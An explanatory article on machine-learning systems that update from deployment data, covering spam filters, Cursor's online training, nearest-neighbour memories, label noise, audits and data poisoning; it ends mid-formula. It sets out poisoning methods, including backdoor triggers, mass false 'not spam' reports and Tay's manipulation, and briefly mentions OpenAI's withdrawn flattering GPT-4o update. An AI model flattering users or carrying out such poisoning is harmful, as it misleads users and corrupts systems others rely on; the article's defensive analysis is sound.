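# Learning from deployment data: how AI systems update on examples gathered in use, and how bad examples poison them

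## What it means for a system to learn while in use

Engineers train most machine-learning models on a fixed dataset, test and release them, and don't change them until the next version. Some systems keep learning after release from deployment data, which consists of the inputs they receive in use, people's reactions to their answers, and later outcomes. A labelled example is an input stored with the answer it should have. Most labelled examples that a system gathers in use are unverified, meaning no trusted person has checked the label.

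A familiar example is a mail filter, which sorts each arriving message into the inbox or the spam folder and lets users click a button if they disagree. *The War Against Spam*, by Google engineers Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, describes how this worked in Gmail. The system kept running statistics on how much spam each sender sent, based on the filter's own verdicts and users' clicks on "Report Spam" and "Not Spam". It used these statistics to compute a reputation score for each sender, and immediately labeled as spam any message from a sender with a very low score.

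Google does this because mail changes. During a determined campaign, such as a phishing attack on one bank's customers, the source and wording of the messages can change hourly, so the filter has to adapt from few examples. This is an example of distribution shift, a change over time in the inputs or their correct labels. Distribution shift also affects detectors that monitor industrial plants for cyberattacks. Operators often retrain these detectors on data from the running plant because the normal readings drift, according to the US standards institute NIST (2025).

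### The update loop

The mail filter's loop begins when a message arrives and the filter classifies it. If the user clicks, the message gets a label. The operator then decides, either directly or through a written rule, whether to add the example to the system's memory or training set. This decision is called admission. The system then updates and sorts the next day's mail, which changes what users see and therefore what they click on.

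The same loop now runs in products built on large language models. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor, a code editor company, updates its coding model, Composer, in a cycle of about five hours. Cursor puts a version of the model in front of users, collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from their sessions, and turns their reactions into rewards, numbers that score what the model did. Engineers then adjust the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, test the new version, and deploy it if they find no serious regression.

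The choice of which examples to admit to training can affect what a system learns. Cursor's Composer calls tools, for instance to read a file or run a terminal command, and the engineers at first discarded every example with an invalid tool call. Because a discarded example carried no penalty, training favoured broken tool calls on the tasks where the model was likely to fail. The engineers had to put these examples back into training as negative ones.

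Each update in the loop also changes the supply of data for the next. Cursor also has a smaller model, Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and learns from whether the programmer accepts it. Jain (2025) reported in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that after training on these reactions, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. This made the product better, but it also left users with fewer suggestions to judge, and none in situations where the model had stopped making them.

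Systems differ in how often they update. Some update after every example, while others collect examples and update in periodic batches. Tab's cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours in September 2025, when, by Jain's account, most other providers of language models released a new model only every few months. Jackson and colleagues add that user feedback is noisy and that they need large batches to see any progress. Full retraining is the slowest option, since engineers set the old weights aside and train from scratch on old and new data together. Updating in batches gives the operator a natural point to test the new version before users get it, which updating after every example lacks unless someone builds one in.

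### Stored examples and adjusted weights

A system can store what it learns in use in a memory of examples or in the model's weights. Memory-based updating adds, removes or reweights stored examples while the weights stay fixed. Gradient-based continual learning repeatedly adjusts the weights on new data as it arrives.

Stored examples are useful only if the system can find the relevant ones, and it needs embeddings to do that. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from an input, so that similar inputs lie close together. Suppose a model turns each message into two numbers (real embeddings have hundreds or more). "You have won a prize" becomes (0.9, 0.1), "Claim your reward" becomes (0.8, 0.2), and "Minutes of Tuesday's meeting" becomes (0.1, 0.9). The first message is 0.14 from the second and 1.13 from the third.

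The k-nearest-neighbour rule (kNN) labels a new input by majority vote of the k stored examples closest to it. Suppose the memory holds the three messages above, the first two marked "spam" and the minutes "not spam", plus a garden shop's sale notice at (0.6, 0.3), also "not spam". A new message, "Your voucher is waiting", is at (0.7, 0.2). With k = 3, its neighbours are the reward message, the sale notice and the prize message, so "spam" wins by two votes to one. Now suppose a user mistakenly clicks "not spam" on a similar voucher message at (0.7, 0.25). That example becomes the nearest neighbour, the prize message drops out of the top three, and the vote flips without any retraining. Mallen and Bridge, in *k-Most-Influential Neighbours*, count it as an advantage of kNN that a new example affects the very next answer, whereas a trained model usually waits for a periodic, resource-intensive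 rebuild. They also call kNN notably sensitive to wrong examples, and in the voucher case the mistaken label takes effect as immediately as a correct one would.

Gradient-based learning starts from a loss, a number that measures how far the model's answer lies from the label. Take a filter with a single weight w, tied to the word "prize", which puts the probability of spam at 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ) for any message containing that word. With w = 0 the probability is 0.5. A user clicks "spam". The usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the filter gave to the correct label, here 0.69. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as w changes, here −0.5, so raising w lowers the loss. One gradient step subtracts the gradient, multiplied by a chosen step size, from the weight. With an exaggerated step size of 1, w rises to 0.5, the probability of spam to 0.62, and the loss falls to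 0.47. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, write the same step for a whole model as

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇ℓ(θₜ, zₜ)

where θₜ stands for all the weights at time t, zₜ for the example that has just arrived, ℓ for the loss, ∇ℓ for its gradient and η for the step size.

After the step, the click exists in the model only as part of w, which affects how the model treats every message that contains "prize", including those from a charity raffle. An operator can delete the voucher example from the memory, but a gradient step leaves no entry to delete. Training on new data can also make the model worse at what it did well before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and try to limit it by replay, which mixes old examples into the new data.

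### Where bad examples come from

Users sometimes label email wrongly by clicking the wrong button or reporting a newsletter they once signed up for. Wrong labels given without intent to harm are called label noise. Spam filters reached near-perfect results in the TREC evaluations, a series of public tests, but the feedback they received there was perfectly accurate. *Filtering Email Spam in the Presence of Noisy User Feedback* (2008) argues that real feedback is "often mistaken, inconsistent, or even maliciously inaccurate", and reports that such feedback can harm filters.

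Labels can also conflict when no one has made a mistake. *Improving Spam Filtering by Detecting Gray Mail* (2007) uses the term gray mail for messages that a reasonable person could call either spam or good, and notes that users often disagree about them. The garden shop's sale notice is one example. Google defines spam as anything the user does not want, which makes conflict unavoidable because some people want bulk mail and others don't. A click that is right for the person who made it is then wrong as a label for everyone. According to *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail* (2008), even an optimal filter does poorly on such messages unless it takes each user's preferences into account, so more data alone won't resolve the conflict.

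The system's own errors can also become its training labels. Users give feedback only when they notice an error, so the operator has to infer labels for all other mail, and the obvious inference is that the filter was right. Suppose 1,000 copies of a new kind of spam reach inboxes and 300 recipients report them. The other 700 copies may then enter the training data as good mail, and the filter learns that this kind of message is usually good mail. Taylor and colleagues describe this danger for any spam campaign that fewer than half of the recipients report. They consider the opposite error worse, because many users rarely open the spam folder, so good mail put there by mistake keeps its wrong label. Google used several rules of thumb for choosing training messages to reduce the problem.

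Finally, attackers can poison the data by deliberately supplying training or memory examples to change a system's behaviour. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly report huge amounts of spam to Gmail as "not spam", and counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. He did not say how far any of them shifted the filter, so this is evidence that people try such attacks at scale, but not that the attacks work. False reports can also target legitimate content, as in 2017, when a group of users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to push the CNN app down in the app stores.

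### What an attacker may want

NIST classifies poisoning attacks by the attacker's aim. In an availability attack, the attacker wants to cause general damage, making the system so unreliable that people stop using it. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in 2008 that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make SpamBayes, a statistical mail filter, useless. According to NIST, the attacker writes spam that contains long runs of words from ordinary mail. The filter learns to associate those words with spam and starts blocking legitimate messages. The attacker's messages are correctly labeled as spam, so checking every label would not keep them out of the training data.

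A second aim is to cause one chosen error, or a small set of them, while everything else keeps working. Nelson and colleagues also demonstrated this, with an attack that kept victims from receiving particular emails. According to NIST, an attacker who controls labels can do this simply by inserting several examples that resemble the target but have the wrong label, which the model then learns.

The remaining aim is to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen feature, called the trigger. In the first published case, BadNets (2017), Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels of those images to a class they had chosen. The trained model then assigned any image with the patch to that class. A spammer could try the same by sending harmless messages that all contain an unusual reference number, having them reported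 as "not spam", and months later putting the number in a phishing message.

Some of these aims are easier to detect than others. General damage lowers ordinary accuracy figures, so NIST considers it usually detectable. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) stresses that a model with a backdoor keeps its high accuracy on clean inputs, and a single chosen error is too rare to affect average accuracy. The spammers who targeted Gmail wanted its filter to keep working on everyone's mail except their own, which is a broader aim than one error but much narrower than general damage.

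### Why a system in use is a different target

Early research on poisoning mostly dealt with fixed datasets. The attacker plants bad examples, the victim trains once, and that training run determines whether the attack succeeds. In *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, Wang and Chaudhuri (2018) noted that attacks on systems whose data arrives as a stream were still poorly understood, and set out to study them systematically.

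*An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) distinguishes two kinds of attacker on systems that learn from a stream of data. A "semi-online" attacker knows the entire stream in advance and cares only about the final model. A "fully-online" attacker sees only the data that has arrived so far, can insert examples only at fixed points, and wants to raise the error over the whole period. The fully-online attacker is more realistic, and is at a disadvantage because it has to act without knowing what honest users will send next.

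In return, the attacker can watch the result and try again. Zhang and colleagues model an attacker who sees each example and the current weights, alters the example at some cost, and sees the weights that result. The attacker plans several steps ahead using its best guess about future data, carries out only the first step, improves the guess, and plans again. The researchers prove that planning with a guessed data distribution instead of the true one adds at most γCε/(1 − γ)² to the attacker's total cost. Here ε measures the distance between the two distributions, C is the largest possible cost of a single step, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the attacker gives each later step relative to the one before. When the stream draws on a finite set of examples, a version of this bound shrinks with the square root of the number of examples seen, so seeing four times as many halves it. The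 bound is weak for a patient attacker, though. At γ = 0.99, it is uninformative until ε falls to about 0.01. Better evidence comes from experiments, in which the attacks came close to the best possible on both synthetic and real data.

This attacker reads the model's weights at every step and can alter every example, and the honest data never drifts. A spammer sees only whether a message arrived, but that is still feedback, and it is easy to get. Taylor and colleagues report that spammers create thousands of accounts and regularly test whether their messages get through. The harm from poisoning also may not grow in proportion to the effort. *Attacks on Online Learners* (2023) found, in a simple model, that accuracy dropped dramatically once the attack passed a critical strength. This suggests that an operator who sees little harm from small attacks should not assume a somewhat larger one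 will be similarly harmless.

Hiding the result from attackers can also leave more of a filter's mistakes uncorrected. If Gmail had sorted each user's spam folder so that the least spam-like messages were easiest to find, users would have caught and corrected more of these mistakes. Google's engineers considered this a risk because spammers could have used the same ordering to see how close each test message had come to the inbox.

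## Collecting labels during use and measuring how often they are wrong

An operator can label a running system's examples from five sources: outcomes that settle whether an answer was right, corrections by paid reviewers, users' deliberate reactions, user behaviour that the operator interprets as a reaction, and the system's own predictions. These are ordered roughly from most to least trustworthy, but also roughly from scarcest to most plentiful, so an operator who needs many labels soon has to take most of them from the less trustworthy sources.

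### Confirmed outcomes

*Nearest Neighbour Classifiers for Streaming Data with Delayed Labelling* (Kuncheva and Sánchez, 2008) gives the example of a bank manager who uses a classifier to help decide on loans. If the bank grants a loan, the correct label (good loan or bad loan) arrives a couple of years later, when the client is either making regular repayments or failing to. The label depends on the client's repayments rather than on anyone's choice at the bank, so a client can get a good label only by repaying.

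The labels take two years to arrive. In that time salaries and prices rise, and a salary that once qualified for a loan may no longer do so, so the labels describe an earlier population of applicants. Applicants the bank turned down never get a label, so if the classifier wrongly rejects a certain kind of client, the bank will have no repayment records with which to correct it.

Some systems can get a confirmation within seconds. Face ID unlocks an iPhone when a new capture of the user's face is close enough to the stored data, a mathematical representation that works much like an embedding. According to Apple's *Facial matching security*, if a capture comes close but fails to match and the user immediately enters the passcode, Face ID takes another capture and adds its representation to the stored data. This lets it adjust to changes such as a new beard or different makeup. Apple describes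 changes only to the stored data, not to the neural networks, so this is a small case of memory-based updating. Face ID discards the added representation after a finite number of matches, or earlier if the user stops matching against it.

The passcode supplies the label "owner", but it only proves that someone knows the passcode. MacRumors' *Face ID Appears to Fail at Telling Apart Brothers Who Aren't Twins* (2017) covered two brothers who posted a video of them both unlocking the same phone. In a follow-up video, they explained that Face ID rejected the second brother at first, but began to accept him after several passcode entries that followed failed attempts. This is the brothers' own account, but it fits the mechanism Apple documents. Requiring a near match keeps out most strangers' faces but protects least against close relatives, who are also among the people most likely to know the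 passcode.

### Corrections by paid reviewers

An operator who pays people to check examples chooses the reviewers, writes their instructions and decides what they see, so outsiders have little room to interfere. The labels arrive only as fast as the reviewers can work, and cost limits how many labels the operator can collect.

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, trained a classifier to predict whether people would call a chatbot message good or bad. With 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions from users of BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to the US public in August 2022, the classifier was right on 80.7% of test messages. With about a quarter as many labels, 22,928 judgments from crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online), it was right on 88.8%. Part of the gap may come from the test, because its labels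 also came from paid annotators and it included only messages on which all three annotators agreed.

Xu and colleagues also used crowdworkers' labels to retrain BlenderBot's safety classifier, which screens replies before users see them. Its F1 score for recognising unsafe messages from the deployment rose from 51 to 98. (F1 falls with both misses and false alarms, and its maximum is 100.) This overstates the improvement, because the unsafe messages in the data are the ones the old version had let through. The score hardly changed on three of four older test sets and fell from 86 to 79 on the fourth.

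Reviewers do worse when the material goes beyond what they know. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had people check a language model that judged whether a revised answer had fixed a given problem. They measured agreement between the people and the model with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.81 on maths, logic and programming answers that the researchers had deliberately damaged, so that the fault was known. It was 0.24 on answers from real conversations, though this doesn't show whether the people or the model made more of the mistakes. The human annotators set aside 16 of the 110 damaged answers as outside their expertise. They also found it so hard to say which of two long answers was better that the researchers didn't use human labels for that task.

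### Reactions that users give on purpose

Buttons are a cheap way to collect labels, and users choose the label themselves within seconds of reading the answer. BlenderBot 3 let users give any message a thumbs up or down and, after a thumbs down, choose a reason. Xu and colleagues analysed 227,637 conversations from the bot's first three and a half months and found that users reacted to fewer than one in twenty of its messages.

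Many of these users were trying to provoke the bot. An automatic safety classifier flagged offensive messages, and the researchers counted a conversation as adversarial if the classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages. By that measure, 60,128 conversations (26%) were adversarial. Xu and colleagues call the cut-off relatively arbitrary, so the figure is rough.

To find out how good users' reactions were as labels, researchers had three crowdworkers judge each sampled bot message and took the majority verdict.

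| Users' reaction to the message | Number of messages | Share that crowdworkers judged good |
|---|---|---|
| Liked | 51,338 | 89.7% |
| No reaction | 2,637,942 | 82.5% |
| Disliked: nonsensical | 26,747 | 53.2% |
| Disliked: inappropriate | 2,272 | 45.8% |
| Disliked: off topic | 21,584 | 38.4% |
| Disliked: other reason | 5,195 | 70.5% |

A like adds little information, because crowdworkers approved of most messages anyway and a like raised that share by only seven points. A dislike is more informative, since a disliked message was about three times as likely to be bad as one without a reaction. But it makes a poor label. When the results are weighted by how often users gave each reason, the crowdworkers judged about 49% of disliked messages good, so an operator who stored every disliked message as "bad" would be wrong about half the time by their standard. Some of the disagreement must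 be a matter of taste, since the crowdworkers had not been part of the conversation and people often differ on what counts as a good reply.

Reactions in adversarial conversations were not much less accurate. Crowdworkers approved of 80.9% of the liked messages in these conversations, compared with 91.7% in ordinary ones, and of 50.0% of the messages flagged as inappropriate, compared with 44.0%. Xu and colleagues infer that many people who were rude to the bot still rated it honestly.

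In experiments with a smaller version of the bot, training directly on the users' reactions raised the share of acceptable replies only from 83.3% to 85.1%. The researchers also trained their classifier on crowdworkers' judgments, users' reactions and existing safety data. When they used it to label all of the bot's messages and trained the bot on those labels instead, the share reached 90.4%. The same classifier graded these replies, which favours the method that relied on it. But human evaluators also rated 94.4% of replies from the full-size successor, BlenderBot 3x, as good, against 85.3% for BlenderBot 3.

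A thumbs-down shows only that something is wrong with an answer, but chatbot users often write what the problem is. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested how much this helps by asking a small language model to repair the answers they had damaged, with varying amounts of feedback. It succeeded in 49% of cases without feedback, 60% when told only that the answer was wrong, 66% when told what the problem was, and 81% when told how to fix it. They then tested 1,000 complaints and corrections from real chats. The small model resolved the issue in 53% of cases when it saw the user's words and 26% when it didn't. For a larger model, the figures were 89% and 70%.

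These figures are good evidence that users' replies contain usable information, but the figures from real chats need some care. In those chats, the judge checked whether the revision did what the user had asked. A revision that followed a mistaken request could therefore count as a success, and a revision written with the request in view had an obvious advantage. The researchers expect the benefit to carry over to training, but they have not trained a model to test this.

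Earlier work had compared answers revised with and without user feedback, found that those revised without it were better on average, and concluded that feedback was too noisy to help. Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at the cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem. On the damaged answers, a strong judge model preferred the larger model's repaired version just 54.6% of the time, and in real chats only 34%. Judges tended to prefer improvements in style. An operator who uses a language model to screen users' corrections may therefore discard those containing information the model could not have worked out for itself.

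Even a sincere and correct complaint can be a bad label for other people, much as gray mail is wanted by some recipients and treated as spam by others. One user in the study asked for a pasta recipe and later added that it should be vegan. A model that sorted the real complaints judged that only 47.9% of them should apply to everyone who asked the same question, and a human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of the verdicts they checked.

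Users who give feedback also differ from users as a whole. For *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, most of whom had given feedback through its interface. Of these, 63.1% were men, more than three quarters were between 18 and 34, and 41.0% had already made serious use of AI or data science tools before ChatGPT. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were the most common form of feedback, used by 76.0%, while only 29.0% had ever written a comment. Daily users were more likely to rate answers than occasional users were. Cooper and Zafiroglu recruited partly through AI forums and say that their sample represents no wider group, so the percentages would not hold for ChatGPT's users today. The tendency for frequent users to give more feedback is more likely to be general, because someone who rarely opens a product has few chances to rate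 it.

Another weakness of feedback buttons is that people may like an answer for the wrong reason. This problem came up with the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

### Behaviour read as a reaction

Most users never press a feedback button, but operators can also take labels from what users do with the answer. Cursor's Tab learns from accepted suggestions, and other products record whether people keep, edit or delete the output. Users still control these labels, though they may not realise they are giving any. The labels arrive within minutes and cost nothing, but the operator has to guess what the behaviour meant.

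*Natural language to SQL in low-code platforms* (Aparicio, Arcadinho and colleagues, 2023) describes this guesswork at OutSystems, whose software lets people build applications with little programming. Its tool turns a request in plain English into a query in SQL, the standard language for retrieving data from databases. Users can then edit the query. The final version is a good label if the user left a correct query alone or corrected a wrong one. But a user may also edit a correct query after changing their mind about what they want, so that the final query no longer matches the recorded request. Or the user may not notice that a query is wrong and leave it unchanged, which looks the same as approval.

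OutSystems trains only on queries that users edited. This keeps unnoticed errors from entering the data as approved answers, but it also discards every query that was right the first time. A second model estimates how well each version of an edited query fits the request, keeps the best version, and drops the example if the fit is too poor. Staff then label what remains. This process left the company with about 1,000 examples from use, compared with 26,000 bought from crowdworkers. It reports that adoption of the tool rose by 240% over the first released model, but it had also changed the model's design in the meantime, so the increase is weak evidence about the effect of the labels.

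### The system's own predictions

A system can label any example immediately by assuming that its own answer was right. After a successful match, for example, Face ID may use the new capture for a finite number of further matches if the quality is sufficient. Such labels can't correct the system's mistakes because they repeat them, as with spam that Gmail users don't report. If Face ID wrongly accepts a relative once, the new capture could make it easier for that relative to be accepted again, though the effect is limited because added captures expire.

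Self-made labels can still be useful as placeholders until the true ones arrive. Kuncheva and Sánchez tested this on 28 datasets with a nearest-neighbour method that stores only the examples it misclassifies. Mistakes can't be confirmed without the true label, so the method counted its answer as a probable mistake if a new example's two nearest neighbours had different labels. It then stored the example with the closer neighbour's label. The true label arrived up to 40 examples later, or in some runs never. If the placeholder was wrong, one version replaced it with the true label and another deleted the example. A third version used no placeholders and waited for the true labels.

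Replacing did best of the three. In 280 comparisons with waiting, it had a significantly lower error in 113 and a significantly higher error in 76. Deleting did worse than a system that never updated more often than it did better. The advantage of replacing did not carry over to a close variant of the method, which also drops stored examples with a poor record. The researchers called that result a catastrophe. They concluded that they had no clear evidence for or against using unlabelled data. Their datasets also did not change over time, whereas a bank's applicants do.

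### Labels that people falsify on purpose

Microsoft's Tay is the best-known case of users turning a chatbot against its maker, but it is still poorly understood. Microsoft released Tay in March 2016 to talk to people on Twitter. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes the line "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets" from the bot's website. Within 24 hours Tay was posting offensive messages, and Microsoft took it offline. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research division, apologised and blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. He said the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one.

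Lee did not explain how the attack worked, according to PCWorld, which adds that many people believed Tay both parroted and learned phrases when users told it to "repeat after me". An entry in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, states as fact, in the copy at PromptRiskDB, that Tay trained on its conversations and that attackers skewed its dataset in this way. That may be right, but it is not Microsoft's account, and a bot that repeats text on command can post offensive messages without learning anything. Tay is therefore good evidence that strangers will organise against a public chatbot within a day, but weak evidence that they can corrupt what a system learns.

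The mass "not spam" reports against Gmail are a clearer example, because the attackers targeted the labels directly. Bursztein, who led Google's research on abuse, calls the technique model skewing, an attempt to shift the classifier's line between good mail and bad. Spammers need many accounts for this, but they don't have to create them all. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) describes bots that take over other people's webmail accounts and use them to vote "not spam" on incoming spam. The filter then mislabels the spam as legitimate, and the computers that send it can keep sending for longer.

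False votes of this kind do more damage than the same number of honest mistakes, because they are all wrong in the same direction on the same messages. In the earlier example, 300 of 1,000 recipients report a new kind of spam. If the filter only counted votes, 301 hijacked accounts among the other recipients would be enough to outvote them.

### Estimating the error rate with an audit

The usual way to find out how many labels are wrong is to draw a random sample and have trusted reviewers check it. Suppose they check 400 labels and find 40 wrong, which gives an estimated error rate of 10%. Another sample of 400 would give a slightly different count. The standard error, which measures how much such estimates typically vary, is

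√(0.1 × 0.9 / 400) = 0.015

and about 95% of samples fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate. The margin is therefore about 3 percentage points either way. It stays practically the same whether the whole collection holds a hundred thousand labels or a hundred million.

That margin covers only random sampling error. If the reviewers also misjudge 5% of labels, right and wrong ones alike, then a true error rate of e produces an average reported rate of 0.95e + 0.05(1 − e). A reported rate of 10% would then mean a true rate of about 5.6%, and nearly half of the 40 "wrong" labels would be the reviewers' own mistakes. Since the BlenderBot crowdworkers and users disagreed so often, and reviewers in the 2026 study struggled with real conversations, reviewer error can easily matter more than sample size.

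An average error rate can also hide large differences between types of label. In the BlenderBot data, crowdworkers disagreed with 10% of likes and 49% of dislikes, but a random sample of all user reactions would show about 30% disagreement overall. A sample of 400 would contain only eight or nine "inappropriate" flags, too few to estimate the error rate for the complaints that matter most for safety. Xu and colleagues avoided this problem by having crowdworkers judge all 2,272 of those flags but only 2,965 of the 51,338 likes.

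An audit of this size is unlikely to detect a small number of planted examples. If poison makes up 0.1% of the data, the chance that a sample of 400 labels contains none of it is 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or about 67%. Reviewers would have to check about 3,000 labels to have a 95% chance of seeing even one poisoned example, and it would probably look like another accidental error among some 300 others. Even a larger sample would not help against correctly labelled poison, as in the SpamBayes attack.

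An operator has a better chance of finding poisoned labels if they arrive all at once. Suppose they make up 0.1% of a month's labels, but all came in on one day out of thirty. They then make up 3% of that day's labels, so a sample of 400 from that day would contain about 12 of them, and they would tend to resemble each other. The operator has to know which day to check, and a sudden rise in "not spam" reports would be one sign.

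## Updating by storing examples: incremental nearest-neighbour methods

The simplest way to use a new label is to store it next to the input it belongs to. A memory-based classifier does this in five steps:

1. It computes the input's embedding with a model whose weights stay fixed.
2. It retrieves the k stored examples whose embeddings are closest.
3. It takes a majority vote of their labels and returns the winner.
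4. It waits for the correct label, from whichever source the operator uses.
5. It stores the embedding and the label as a new example.

Aha, Kibler and Albert (1991), in *Instance-Based Learning Algorithms*, call the simplest version IB1, which uses k = 1 and stores every example. The system makes each prediction before it receives the label and updates its memory, so the operator can compare predictions with labels to track accuracy without a separate test, though the result is only as reliable as the labels. The system has to keep the embedding until the label arrives, which could take two years for a bank loan. It should also keep the original input, because embeddings from different models aren't comparable, and an operator who replaces the embedding model has to recompute every stored embedding.

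Inserting an example can also create a new class. In the earlier example, the prize and reward messages were marked "spam", and the meeting minutes and the garden shop's sale notice were marked "not spam". A user now files a shop receipt at (0.3, 0.5) under a new label, "receipts". The next message is at (0.35, 0.5), only 0.05 from the receipt. With k = 1, the filter labels it "receipts". With k = 3, the sale notice and the minutes outvote the single receipt, so the filter can't assign the new label until there is a second example nearby. If the user files this message under "receipts" too, the filter will label the third such message "receipts". A classifier with trained weights would need a new output and some training before it could assign that label.

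How many examples does such a memory need? Aha and colleagues prove a guarantee for inputs that lie in a square with sides of length 1. With confidence 1 − δ, all but a fraction γ of future inputs will have a stored example within distance ε once the number of examples exceeds

(m/γ) × ln(m/δ), where m = ⌈√2/ε⌉²

and the brackets mean rounding up. For ε = 0.1 and γ = δ = 0.05, that is about 38,000 examples. The requirement grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and in ten dimensions the same guarantee takes more than 10¹⁷. Real inputs do not spread evenly over the whole space, so a memory can work with far fewer, but only if the embedding model places inputs with the same label close together.

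### Searching a large memory

An exact search compares the new input with every stored example. With ten million examples and embeddings of 768 numbers, each answer takes about 7.7 billion multiplications. Older methods such as k-d trees, which repeatedly divide the space in two, avoid many of these comparisons, but they often become much less effective as the number of dimensions grows (Wilson and Martinez, 2000, *Reduction Techniques for Instance-Based Learning Algorithms*). Systems with many stored examples therefore usually use an approximate index, a data structure that finds most of the nearest neighbours quickly but occasionally misses one.

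One kind of index divides the examples into groups, each with a centre. If the ten million examples are in 3,000 groups, a search compares the input with the 3,000 centres and then with the examples in the ten closest groups, for about 36,000 comparisons in total. An insertion finds the nearest centre and adds the example to that group's list. The search can miss a neighbour that lies just inside a group it skipped. Distribution shift can also slow the search, because the operator computed the centres from earlier data. If many messages of a new kind arrive, most of them may land in a few groups, which makes searches slower until the operator computes new centres.

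Another kind of index links the examples in a graph. In an HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world) index, each example has links to a few dozen others nearby. A search starts at an entry point and keeps moving to a linked example that is closer to the input, stopping when there is none. Sparser upper layers of the graph allow long jumps at the start. To insert an example, the index runs the same search and links the new example to the neighbours it finds, so insertion stays fast as the memory grows. Deletion is harder because other searches may pass through the deleted example. Implementations often just mark it as deleted, leave it out of the results and rebuild the graph later.

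Operators measure an index by its recall, the share of the true k nearest neighbours that it returns. They can check this by running an exact search on a sample of inputs. Recall matters more when the memory is supposed to take corrections immediately, because if the index misses the example a user has just corrected, the system will repeat its mistake even though the right answer is stored.

### Choosing what to keep

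Storing every example has some theoretical support. As Aha and colleagues recount, Cover and Hart proved in 1967 that with unlimited data, and under very general conditions, the error rate of the single nearest neighbour is at most twice the lowest rate any method could achieve. Adaptive Continual Memory, a more recent system, keeps every example and searches them with an approximate index. With k above 1, some labels can be wrong as long as correct labels form a majority in each small neighbourhood.

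Early researchers had little storage, so they wanted to keep fewer examples. In 1968 Hart published the condensed nearest-neighbour rule, which looks for a subset of the examples that still classifies the full set correctly. It starts with one random example of each class, then runs through the rest, adding any that the subset misclassifies, and repeats this until a full pass adds nothing. The result is usually not the smallest possible subset, and Angiulli (2007) notes that searching for a small one is computationally hard.

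Hart's rule needs the whole dataset in advance. IB2, from Aha and colleagues, applies the same test once to each example as it arrives, and discards the example if those already stored classify it correctly. The idea is that examples far from the border between classes don't change predictions, so only those near it are worth storing.

The result depends on the order in which messages arrive. Suppose the four messages arrive in the order prize, reward, minutes, sale notice. IB2 stores the prize message, discards the reward message because its nearest stored neighbour is labelled "spam", and stores the other two. The voucher message at (0.7, 0.2) is then closest to the sale notice, so IB2 labels it "not spam". If the reward message had come before the prize message, IB2 would have stored the reward message, discarded the prize message, and labelled the voucher message "spam".

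When a new label disagrees with the memory's prediction, IB2 and Hart's rule store the example, as if the label were right and the memory incomplete. Wrong labels are especially likely to be stored because they tend to disagree with the memory. Aha and Kibler's *Noise-Tolerant Instance-Based Learning Algorithms* reports a simulation in which 10% of incoming labels were wrong, but 28.3% of the examples stored by a forerunner of IB2 had wrong labels.

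Wilson (1972), in *Asymptotic Properties of Nearest Neighbor Rules Using Edited Data*, made the opposite assumption, that a disagreement is evidence against the example's label. His editing rule compares each example with its three nearest neighbours and removes it if the majority have a different label. New inputs are then classified by the single nearest example that remains. Editing saves little space, since it keeps all the examples in the interior of a class. It also tends to remove the first examples of a new class. The first receipt in the example above has only "spam" and "not spam" neighbours, so Wilson's rule would remove it, and would remove the second too if the first had already gone. An operator who wants both editing and new classes has to exempt each new class until its examples have enough neighbours with the same label to be kept.

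The most drastic reduction is to keep one average embedding per class and give each input the label of the nearest average. When the nth example x of a class arrives, the class mean μ changes to

μ + (x − μ)/n

In the mail example, the "spam" mean is (0.85, 0.15) and the "not spam" mean is (0.35, 0.6), so the voucher message falls clearly in "spam". The mistaken "not spam" click at (0.7, 0.25), which flipped the three-neighbour vote earlier, moves the "not spam" mean only to about (0.47, 0.48), and the voucher message stays in "spam". Class means therefore work only if wrong labels are few, or if they shift the means in different directions and roughly cancel.

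They also need each class to be a single cluster. The minutes and the sale notice are both "not spam" but have little in common, and their mean resembles neither. Aha and colleagues warn that in a related method, which averages stored examples, an average can fall outside the class it is supposed to represent. Inputs can then get the wrong label even when every stored label was correct.

### IB3's trial period

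IB3, also from Aha and colleagues, uses later examples to judge whether the memory or the label was wrong when the two disagree. Like IB2, it stores the examples that the memory misclassifies, but it normally does not use a stored example to classify anything until that example is accepted, which requires a good enough record of matching later labels. When a new labelled example arrives, IB3 finds the nearest accepted example and updates the record of every stored example at least as close to the new one, adding a success if its label matches the new label and a failure if it doesn't. If the memory has no accepted examples, IB3 predicts from a stored example picked at random.

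A success rate means little without knowing how common the class is. If 30% of all mail is spam, an example marked "spam" would match about 30% of new labels even if it lay in a random place. IB3 therefore compares an example's accuracy with the frequency of its class, and puts a confidence interval around both. Wilson and Martinez give the formula for the two ends of the interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

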